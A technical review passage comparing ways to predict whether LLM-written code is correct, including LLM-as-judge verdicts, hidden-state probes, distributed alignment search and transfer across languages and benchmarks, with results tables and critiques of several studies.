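An LLM judge is a language model asked whether a program is correct, and its yes-or-no answer is called the verdict. A judge needs no tests or labelled examples. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that judges can approximate human preferences on average, but that their decisions depend on the model, the prompt and the task format.

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models as judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to LiveCodeBench problems, including 2,103 pairs of complete programs. Each pair had one correct and one wrong answer, and the judge had to pick the correct one. Models that reason before answering consistently did better than others. Even Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, beat models of up to 70 billion parameters trained specifically as judges. However, swapping the order of the two answers could change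 a judge's accuracy substantially.

As with within-problem AUROC, a judge can't do well on this test just by recognising hard problems, so it is stricter than the pooled AUROCs that most probe studies report. But a developer with only one program needs to know whether it is correct, and Jiang and colleagues found that judges did worse when they scored each answer separately.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) studied yes-or-no verdicts from five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, on more than 700 tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program. The judges often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected version. Asking for corrections may lead a model to look for faults that aren't there. Jin and Chen propose running both the original program and the judge's corrected version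 on tests before accepting a rejection.

Campos and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder-30B and GPT-OSS-20B judge their own candidate programs by answering yes or no, without any reasoning. The two models reached a balanced accuracy between 57% and 74%, depending on the benchmark and programming language. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of passing programs that the judge accepts and the share of failing programs that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

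These figures can be turned into numbers of programs. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, 55.3% of candidates passed, the judge accepted 58.3%, and its balanced accuracy was 74.4%. If it accepted a share a of the passing programs and a share b of the failing ones, then

0.553a + 0.447b = 0.583

(a + 1 − b) / 2 = 0.744

This gives a = 0.80 and b = 0.31. Of 100 candidates, the judge would accept about 44 that pass and 14 that fail. The table shows the same calculation for both models on both benchmarks. Its numbers are rounded, so they may not add up to exactly 100.

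| Judge and benchmark | Accepted, passes | Accepted, fails | Rejected, passes | Rejected, fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 44 | 14 | 11 | 31 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | 33 | 39 | 7 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, LiveCodeBench | 40 | 5 | 41 | 15 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, BigCodeBench | 25 | 17 | 20 | 37 |

On BigCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder accepts 72 of 100 candidates, and 39 of those 72 (54%) fail. Among all candidates, 60% fail, so its approval is weak evidence that a program is correct. GPT-OSS-20B makes the opposite mistake on LiveCodeBench, where it rejects about half of the programs that pass. Its verdicts there are 55% accurate, while accepting every program would be 80% accurate.

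Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the tests. For example, if a faulty program passes the tests, a judge that rejects it counts as wrong.

### Asking the model and reading its hidden states

An LLM judge answers "yes" whenever it gives "yes" a higher probability than "no". Even if this fixed threshold is badly placed, the probability of "yes" can still rank programs reasonably well. Campos and colleagues compared this probability with a linear probe on the hidden state from which the model produces its answer. Both come from the same pass over the same text, so the comparison shows whether the hidden state contains more usable information than the answer. The table gives the AUROCs for program correctness when the training and test data are of the same kind.

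| Model and data | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 0.815 | 0.844 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | 0.648 | 0.688 |
| Qwen3-Coder, average of three languages | 0.759 | 0.878 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, LiveCodeBench | 0.723 | 0.793 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, BigCodeBench | 0.646 | 0.649 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, average of three languages | 0.696 | 0.859 |

The probe scores higher in every row, but sometimes only slightly. The difference is 0.029 for Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench and only 0.003 for GPT-OSS-20B on BigCodeBench. Repeating an experiment on another machine could change an AUROC by up to 0.02.

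The lead is much larger in the experiments with Python, C++ and Java, at 0.12 and 0.16. These results are for a probe trained and tested on the same language.

The probe also needs labelled examples, here 512 passing and 512 failing programs, while the probability of "yes" needs none. With that many labels, the probe can learn which kinds of problems the model tends to fail, which may account for much of its lead. But labels don't guarantee an improvement, since on BigCodeBench the correctness direction, also derived from labelled programs, scored lower than the probability of "yes" for both models.

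### OPENIA and AutoProbe compared with o4-mini

Bui and colleagues compared OPENIA with two kinds of judge: the model that had written the code, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and o4-mini, a much stronger reasoning model from OpenAI. The table shows their accuracy, averaged over the five models that wrote the programs.

| Test | Model judging its own code | OPENIA | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (OPENIA trained on MBPP) | 43% | 64% | 95% |
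| New tasks from the training benchmark | 49% | 76% | 78% |
| DevEval | 43% | 80% | 75% |

Some of the small models seem to have given nearly every program the same verdict. Magicoder's accuracy on HumanEval was 27%, the share of its programs that are wrong, and its precision and F1 also match those of a judge that rejects everything. Code Llama 13B's results match those of a judge that accepts everything. Bui and colleagues attribute the poor results to the models' overconfidence in their own code, but that can't be why Magicoder rejected its programs. Outperforming such judges is therefore little evidence that OPENIA works well.

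On HumanEval, o4-mini was far more accurate than OPENIA, although this may be partly because the benchmark's published solutions were in its training data. On new tasks from OPENIA's training benchmark, the two were almost equally accurate.

OPENIA was more accurate than o4-mini on DevEval, but so was a baseline that always answered "wrong". OPENIA scored 0.77 and o4-mini 0.76 on weighted F1, which gives less credit for a constant answer.

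Vu and colleagues compared AutoProbe with the same judges and found a similar pattern. Over six models, o4-mini averaged 94% on HumanEval and AutoProbe averaged 67%. On DevEval, o4-mini averaged 76% and AutoProbe 82%. They suggest that o4-mini did worse on DevEval because it couldn't see the other files in each project. Giving it the relevant files might narrow or reverse the gap.

AutoProbe's clearest advantage over o4-mini was in predicting whether static analyzers would find a security flaw, where its accuracy was 82 to 91%, compared with 50 to 69% for o4-mini. But CodeBERT, which takes only the program's text as input, reached 75 to 85% after training on the same labels. Most of AutoProbe's advantage therefore seems to come from training on what the analyzers flag, which o4-mini did not receive, rather than from the hidden states.

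### Whether reasoning improves a judge

The strong results for o4-mini could come from its reasoning or from its being a more capable model. Campos and colleagues tested reasoning separately by letting GPT-OSS-20B reason about 498 of its own programs before giving a verdict. Its balanced accuracy rose from 62.4% to 67.8%, and the AUROC of its probability of "yes" rose from 0.68 to 0.73. The model typically generated about 1,100 tokens per program.

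The probe's AUROC of 0.859 for GPT-OSS-20B is well above 0.73, but the two figures come from different sets of programs. The probe also had training examples in the same language, and its lead disappears in a new language, as the transfer results will show.

These experiments don't show how a probe would compare with a strong reasoning judge on harder problems. GPT-OSS-20B is a fairly weak judge even with reasoning, and o4-mini's best results are on HumanEval, whose problems are short and easy. Testing a current reasoning model and a probe on the same LiveCodeBench programs would be more informative.

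### Predicting when to trust a verdict

A developer who uses an LLM judge may want to know which verdicts to trust. A verdict is correct if the judge accepts a program that passes or rejects one that fails. Campos and colleagues trained a second probe to predict whether the verdict was correct, and compared this probe with the probability the model assigned to its own answer.

The table gives AUROCs for training and testing on the same kind of data. The last column is a simple baseline calculated from the numbers of accepted and rejected programs. It is based only on whether the verdict is yes or no, and assigns higher confidence to whichever answer is more often right.

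| Judge and data | Probability of the given answer | Probe | Yes or no alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 0.672 | 0.699 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | 0.555 | 0.639 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-Coder, average of three languages | 0.644 | 0.761 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, LiveCodeBench | 0.569 | 0.829 | 0.81 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, BigCodeBench | 0.597 | 0.507 | 0.53 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, average of three languages | 0.542 | 0.774 | 0.70 |

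The probe's best result, an AUROC of 0.829 for GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench, is only slightly better than this baseline's 0.81. About 55% of the programs in that case are correct. The baseline accepts 73% of the correct programs and rejects 90% of the wrong ones, and the AUROC of a score with only two values is the average of these two rates.

A probe could easily learn this rule, because it reads the hidden state that determines the answer. The probability of the given answer can't reflect the rule, because it is high for both a confident "yes" and a confident "no". A developer could correct much of this judge's bias without a probe, by lowering the probability of "yes" required to accept a program.

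The probe seems to detect something beyond this bias in the three-language experiments, where it beats both alternatives for both models. On BigCodeBench, it is only slightly better than the simple rule for Qwen3-Coder and at chance for GPT-OSS-20B. These comparisons are approximate because the baseline uses one of the researchers' three splits of the problems, while the other figures are averages over all three.

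### What each method costs and requires

The table compares the resources needed to check one program. The reasoning figure is for GPT-OSS-20B, and the attribution graph figure is for the 2-billion-parameter model in CodeCircuit.

| Method | Computation | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on states saved during generation | About 0.6 milliseconds | Model weights, labelled programs |
| Probability of "yes" | One pass over the task and program | Access to token probabilities |
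| Probe on a judging pass | One pass and a small classifier | Model weights, labelled programs |
| Judge that reasons | About 1,100 generated tokens | Access to any capable model |
| Attribution graphs | Up to 128 backward passes per line | Model weights, transcoders, labelled lines |
| Tests | One run of the program per test | Tests and a working environment |

A judge that answers directly can process the whole prompt in a single pass. Reasoning takes much longer because each generated token normally needs its own pass.

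Tests often take little time to run once they exist. When Ribeiro and Devanbu reproduced RankEF, running the programs took much less time than generating them. Writing the tests and setting up a safe environment for running the program usually take more work. A probe therefore saves little on short programs like these if the project already has good tests. It could save more when each test run is slow, or when nobody has written tests for the new code.

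A probe also takes work to set up. Vu and colleagues needed about 125 GPU-hours to collect the hidden states, although they did this while generating the programs. The programs also need labels, which usually come from running tests, so a probe doesn't remove the need for tests altogether. In their experiments, AutoProbe did worse on a model it hadn't been trained on, so a developer who switches models would probably have to collect new examples.

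Developers who use a closed model through an API can't read its hidden states. The company that runs the model could offer a probe score, or developers could run an open-weight model over the finished program and read that model's hidden states instead. An LLM judge is simpler here because it needs only the text of the task and the program.

### Using a cheap score to decide what to test

A score that is quick to compute can help a developer choose which programs to test when there isn't time to test them all. Suppose a developer has 100 LiveCodeBench candidates from Qwen3-Coder and tests only the 42 that the model rejects as a judge. By the earlier calculation, the developer would find about 31 of the 45 failing programs, and the other 11 tested would pass. Testing 42 programs chosen at random would find only about 19 failing ones. However, about 14 failing programs would remain untested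 among the 58 that the judge accepts.

Testing only the programs that the judge rejects is much less useful on BigCodeBench. The judge rejects 28 programs, and testing them finds 21 failing ones, compared with 17 for 28 programs chosen at random. Another 39 failing programs would go untested. A probe might improve on this somewhat, since its AUROC is 0.688 compared with 0.648 for the probability of "yes", but many failing programs would still go untested.

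Bui and colleagues tried a stricter approach, discarding every program that OPENIA labelled wrong. This raised the average rate of passed tests by 6 to 86% in relative terms, and by at least 53% on DevEval. However, a 53% increase would raise a rate of 20% only to about 31%, so the remaining programs still need testing.

They also suggest retraining OPENIA regularly on data collected while it is in use. But if developers test only the low-scoring programs, the new labeled data will include no faulty programs that scored high. Testing a small random sample of the high-scoring programs would provide such examples and show how many faulty programs the score misses.

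## Transfer to other programming languages and benchmarks

Developers who use a probe will eventually apply it to code unlike the programs it was trained on. One claim in the research is that a model's internal signals reflect correctness in several programming languages, which researchers can test by training a separate probe for each language. A much stronger claim is that the signal is the same in every language, so that a probe trained on Python also works on Java. Researchers can test this only by applying a probe to a language it wasn't trained on, which is called a language shift. A developer with no labelled programs in the new language needs the stronger claim to be true.

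### CodeCircuit in a new language

He et al. tested both claims for CodeCircuit, which uses attribution graphs to predict whether lines of code are correct. The table gives the AUROCs. The output confidence column uses the highest token probability, and the next column shows the best of all eight baselines.

| Test language | Output confidence | Best baseline | Trained on the same language | Trained on another language |
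|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.513 | 0.514 | 0.799 | 0.554 (Java), 0.532 (C++) |
| Java | 0.563 | 0.575 | 0.681 | 0.622 (Python), 0.587 (C++) |
| C++ | 0.541 | 0.591 | 0.722 | 0.593 (Java), 0.571 (Python) |

CodeCircuit's average lead over output confidence falls from 0.195 within a language to 0.038 in a new language, a loss of about four fifths. Compared with the best baseline for each language, the average lead is less than 0.02, and the classifier trained on Python does worse than that baseline on C++. He and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so it is hard to know whether differences this small would recur. They describe the results as robust generalization and conclude that code errors show "universal structural pathologies", but the results support a much weaker conclusion.

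Even this small lead may overstate how well the classifier transfers. The three datasets contain the same tasks, and He and colleagues don't say whether a task could appear in Java in the training data and in Python in the test data. In all three languages, GPT-4o labelled every line after the first error as wrong, so a classifier that estimates a line's position could transfer to some extent without recognising errors.

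Position doesn't easily explain the large drop in AUROC, since it should help in every language. The drop would make more sense if lines from the same program appeared in both the training and test data, because that can only happen when both are in the same language. The drop could also mean that the graphs of faulty lines differ between languages.

He and colleagues also point out that plots of the graph summaries look similar for the three languages. This is weak evidence for a universal signature, because plots can look similar even if a classifier needs different rules to separate correct from incorrect lines in each language.

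### The same problems in Python, C++ and Java

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* has a better design for testing transfer. Campos and colleagues used 454 LiveCodeBench problems that had Python, C++ and Java versions. Qwen3-Coder-30B and GPT-OSS-20B wrote candidate solutions in all three languages, and the correctness labels came from tests. The researchers used the same split of problems into training, validation and test sets for every language, so a problem in the Python training set could not reappear in the Java test set.

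They trained each predictor on one language and tested it on the other two, which gives six train-test pairs. They chose the layer using only the training language, as a developer would have to, and repeated the experiment with three splits of the problems. The table gives the average AUROCs for predicting whether a program is correct. Output confidence is again the probability of "yes", and the probe uses activations from the same judging pass.

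| Method | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | GPT-OSS-20B, same language | GPT-OSS-20B, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| Probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| Correctness direction | 0.807 | 0.799 | 0.760 | 0.666 |

The researchers tested for significance by resampling the problems 2,000 times and allowing for variation between the three divisions. For Qwen3-Coder in a new language, the correctness direction was still significantly better than output confidence, but the probe's lead of 0.035 was not significant. For GPT-OSS-20B, no trained method was significantly better than output confidence. The probe's score of 0.693 was below the 0.73 that GPT-OSS-20B reached as a judge with reasoning.

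Output confidence hardly changes because it involves almost no training beyond choosing a temperature, which rescales the probabilities. Each language is the test language in two of the six combinations, so the two averages for output confidence would be identical if the temperature stayed the same. Output confidence could therefore work better in some languages than in others even though its average is stable.

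A probe can use any feature of the hidden state that correlates with correctness in its training language, including patterns that don't exist in other languages. The correctness direction has less opportunity to pick up such patterns because it comes from pairs of candidates for the same problem in the same language. This may be why it lost only 0.009 for Qwen3-Coder, but it lost 0.094 for GPT-OSS-20B, so pairing doesn't reliably prevent the loss. Both programs in each pair also came from the same model, so differences in authorship can't explain these results, as they could for reference solutions.

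### Finding where the model keeps its verdict

A possible remedy is to read only the part of the hidden state that the model uses to produce its answer. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on natural-language tasks with Llama 3 8B. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price was between two bounds. Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign lowered the AUROC of an ordinary probe from 0.955 to 0.627. The AUROC of counterfactual simulation, a method based on the parts of the hidden state that control the answer, fell only from 0.907 to 0.856. The method did best in eight of ten such changes.

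Campos and colleagues adapted this approach to code and explain it by analogy with debugging. A programmer runs a program on two inputs and pauses both runs at the same point. The programmer then copies one variable's value from the second run into the first and lets the first continue. If the first run now produces the output expected from the second, that variable controls the output.

A language model has no named variables to copy, and its assessment of a program may be spread over many of the numbers in a hidden state. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore learns which directions to copy. If h(b) is the hidden state of the run to be changed (the base) and h(s) is that of the run to copy from (the source), the changed state is

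h′ = h(b) + RRᵀ(h(s) − h(b))

The columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1, and RRᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along them. For example, suppose hidden states have two numbers and R contains the single direction (0.71, 0.71). With h(b) = (1, 3) and h(s) = (5, 1), the difference is (4, −2), and its part along R is (1, 1). The changed state is therefore (2, 4). DAS has copied the sum of the two numbers, 6, from the source, while the second number is still 2 larger than the first, as in the base.

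In the experiment, R had six directions. The researchers trained R, but not the language model, on pairs of programs that the model had judged correctly, often from different problems. The goal was for the model to give the source program's verdict after the swap, so a "yes" had to become "no" if the source program was faulty. DAS took several GPU-hours per layer, so the researchers tried it at only a few layers.

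The researchers used the result in two ways. The first, counterfactual simulation, copies the six-dimensional part of a candidate's state into 16 other runs and measures how consistently those runs then give the candidate's answer. A state that clearly represents "yes" or "no" should change the other runs' answers to match, while an uncertain state should not. The second predicts whether the program is correct by averaging the probability of "yes" over the 16 runs.

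The value probe is a linear classifier that takes only the six numbers Rᵀh as input and needs no extra runs. For program correctness, it is trained on passing and failing programs like any other probe. To predict whether a verdict is correct, it is first trained to predict the verdict itself, using only correctly judged programs. Its score for a new candidate is then |p − 1/2|, the distance of its prediction p from an even chance, so a clear "yes" and a clear "no" both count as reliable.

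### Better predictions for one model's verdicts

The table shows how well each method predicts whether the model's verdict is correct.

| Method | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | GPT-OSS-20B, same language | GPT-OSS-20B, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
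| Value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the value probe did as well as the ordinary probe in the language it was trained on, and its performance dropped much less in a new one. Campos and colleagues compared it with whichever of the two simpler methods did better in each of the six combinations. This is a strict test because nobody could know in advance which method that would be. The value probe's AUROC was still higher by 0.042 ± 0.021, and it was higher in all three divisions of the problems. Counterfactual simulation had the same average AUROC as the value probe but varied more, so its advantage over the simpler methods is less certain. For GPT-OSS-20B, neither the value probe nor counterfactual simulation was significantly better than the simpler methods.

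The ordinary probe's largest loss for Qwen3-Coder came when it moved from C++ to Python, where its AUROC fell from 0.874 to 0.636. Differences in how often the model's "yes" and "no" answers were right may explain part of this drop. The same kind of calculation as in the comparison with LLM judges gives an accuracy of about 83% for Qwen3-Coder's "no" answers in C++ and only 39% for its "yes" answers. A rule that scored every "no" as more likely to be right than any "yes" would have an AUROC of about 0.73 in C++. In Python the gap in accuracy was much smaller, and the rule would reach only 0.57. A probe trained on C++ could learn this rule and then lose much of its benefit in Python. The value probe's AUROC fell from 0.814 to 0.731. It can't use the rule as easily, because its score is high for a clear answer of either kind.

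The GPT-OSS-20B results look weaker when compared with the same rule, which trusts the model's "yes" more than its "no". This model's "yes" was right more often than its "no" in all three languages, so the rule would carry over from one language to another. The rule's average AUROC is about 0.70, roughly the same as the best result in the table for a new language. For Qwen3-Coder, the rule averages only about 0.62, well below the value probe's 0.728.

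The researchers also trained the value probe on random six-dimensional subspaces of the hidden state, to check whether it does well only because six inputs are too few to learn many patterns specific to one language. For Qwen3-Coder in a new language, these scored 0.48 to 0.61, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the subspace found by DAS, so the choice of directions matters. The researchers don't report results for a probe trained on the full hidden state to recognise the verdict and scored in the same way, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from changing what the probe learns.

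In some later layers of GPT-OSS-20B, swapping the six-dimensional part produced the intended verdict 91 to 95% of the time, but the value probe's AUROC in a new language was only 0.52 to 0.58, no better than with random directions. The probe did better at earlier layers, where the swap worked only 54 to 64% of the time. Knowing where a model's answer is located may therefore help little in judging whether it is right, and researchers still need labelled examples to find out which layers are useful.

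DAS did not clearly improve predictions of program correctness. In a new programming language, the value probe scored 0.810 and counterfactual simulation 0.806 for Qwen3-Coder. Both were significantly better than output confidence, but neither beat the best simpler method in each combination. For GPT-OSS-20B, the value probe scored 0.666, significantly worse than the best simpler method.

### Training on one benchmark and testing on another

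In a benchmark shift, the language stays the same but the tasks change. Campos and colleagues trained predictors on the competition problems in LiveCodeBench and tested them on the library tasks in BigCodeBench, then did the reverse, all in Python. Each pair of columns in the table uses the same test data.

| Prediction and method | LiveCodeBench, trained on it | LiveCodeBench, trained on BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench, trained on it | BigCodeBench, trained on LiveCodeBench |
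|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, Qwen3-Coder: output confidence | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.648 | 0.650 |
| Program, Qwen3-Coder: probe | 0.844 | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.656 |
| Program, Qwen3-Coder: value probe | 0.838 | 0.815 | 0.664 | 0.642 |
| Program, GPT-OSS-20B: output confidence | 0.723 | 0.721 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| Program, GPT-OSS-20B: probe | 0.793 | 0.690 | 0.649 | 0.575 |
| Program, GPT-OSS-20B: value probe | 0.803 | 0.712 | 0.652 | 0.638 |
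| Verdict, Qwen3-Coder: output confidence | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.555 | 0.552 |
| Verdict, Qwen3-Coder: probe | 0.699 | 0.516 | 0.639 | 0.480 |
| Verdict, Qwen3-Coder: value probe | 0.740 | 0.695 | 0.579 | 0.485 |
| Verdict, GPT-OSS-20B: output confidence | 0.569 | 0.544 | 0.597 | 0.598 |
| Verdict, GPT-OSS-20B: probe | 0.829 | 0.476 | 0.507 | 0.478 |
| Verdict, GPT-OSS-20B: value probe | 0.695 | 0.605 | 0.600 | 0.599 |

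Predictions of program correctness remained well above chance in both directions of transfer. The correctness direction and counterfactual simulation, which the table leaves out, also stayed between 0.58 and 0.81. But training on labelled programs no longer gave an advantage over output confidence. For each model and direction of transfer, the best trained method was at most 0.006 better, which is less than the variation between reruns. A developer whose only labelled programs come from another benchmark could do about as well by using the probability of "yes" instead.

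Predictions about verdicts transferred much worse. The probe's score for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.829 on LiveCodeBench to 0.478 on BigCodeBench, slightly below guessing. For Qwen3-Coder, every trained method fell below 0.5 when transferred from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench. In the other direction, the value probe scored 0.695 and counterfactual simulation 0.680, only slightly above the 0.669 that output confidence reached without any labels.

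Campos and colleagues explain the difference between the two predictions mainly by problem difficulty, which accounts for much of what a predictor of program correctness detects. Similar kinds of problems may well be hard for a model on both benchmarks, so information about difficulty would still be useful after the shift.

A judge's reliability also depends on its bias, which can change completely between benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-20B's "yes" verdicts were correct about 90% of the time and its "no" verdicts only about 27%. On BigCodeBench, the figures were about 60% and 65%. A probe that had learned to rate "yes" verdicts as more reliable would then rank the verdicts slightly worse than chance, which is close to the observed result. For Qwen3-Coder, the accuracy of "yes" verdicts fell from about 76% to 46%, while the accuracy of "no" verdicts stayed at about 75%. The change in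 bias probably explains much of the failed transfer, although nobody has tested this by removing the bias first.

EigenScore needs no training, so it can't lose accuracy from being trained on one benchmark and tested on another. It predicted the correctness of Qwen3-Coder's solutions to BigCodeBench problems with an AUROC of 0.658, slightly better than the methods trained on LiveCodeBench (0.618 to 0.652). But averaging output confidence over the same candidates, which also needs no labels, gave 0.670.

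### Bugs in Java code

Other studies look for signs of errors in Java but answer different questions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) gave two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, buggy Java functions paired with their corrected versions. The bugs were already in the code or had been added by people, so the study is about detecting other people's mistakes rather than errors in a model's own output.

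The researchers passed the models' hidden states through ready-made sparse autoencoders. They kept the features whose activation differed most between buggy and corrected functions and trained an ensemble of decision trees on those features.

| Dataset | Bugs | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java | 90 | 0.89 |
| Defects4J | 488 | 0.76 |
| HumanEval in Java | 162 | 0.67 |

Half of the functions in each dataset are buggy, so calling every function buggy would give an F1 of 0.67, the same as the best result on HumanEval. The result of 0.89 is much better, but its test set had only about 36 functions. The researchers tried every layer and different numbers of features, but they describe only a training set and a test set for this method. If they chose the best setting by its test results, the score is probably too high.

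Melo and colleagues also tested transfer, but only from one Java dataset to another. When the classifier moved to HumanEval, performance dropped the most with features from GPT-2 Small. They warn that the features may reflect superficial patterns, because sparse autoencoders can find equally interpretable features in untrained models. The study is therefore only some evidence for a signal in Java.

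### Moving from Python to Java with PtTrust

The evaluation of PtTrust, the line-level detector from the discussion of faulty lines, comes closer to a test across languages. Huang, Ma and colleagues trained its final classifier only on Python, then applied it to Java repair and Python-to-Java translation. They measured what share of the faulty tokens was in the line each method ranked as riskiest.

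On translation with Code Llama 34B, that share was 22.3% for PtTrust, 14.2% for an ordinary probe and 4.0% for a score based on the model's token probabilities. On Java repair, the token-probability score beat the ordinary probe for all three models in the study, and with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B it also beat PtTrust, by 25.4% to 19.3%. PtTrust was also less accurate than the token-probability score at recognising whole programs that were wrong, on translations from two of the three models.

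These results don't isolate the effect of the language, because the task changed as well. PtTrust's training data also included Java errors. Its autoencoder was trained on code in several languages, and part of this training separated the representations of correct and faulty lines, some of them from datasets with marked bugs. PtTrust may therefore transfer better than a probe trained only on Python, but it needed data from other languages to do so.

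### Languages with little or no evidence

*CodeTD* (2026) extends the evidence to Go, Rust and Lua, as well as Java. It detects faulty code from the structure of a model's attention instead of its hidden states, and it outperformed other attention-based detectors in about 84% of comparisons. Several individual features predicted errors well in all four languages, which makes them good candidates for a cross-language detector. Testing this properly would require training a detector on one language and applying it unchanged to the others.

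The controlled comparisons of transfer cover only Python, Java and C++, which are all widely used and have much in common. There seems to be no published test of transferring a correctness probe to or from JavaScript, C#, SQL or a functional language such as Haskell. The C++ and Java results from Campos and colleagues also come entirely from competition problems, so they don't show how well a probe transfers when both the language and the kind of task change, such as when a developer trains a probe on LiveCodeBench and uses it on a company's Java code.
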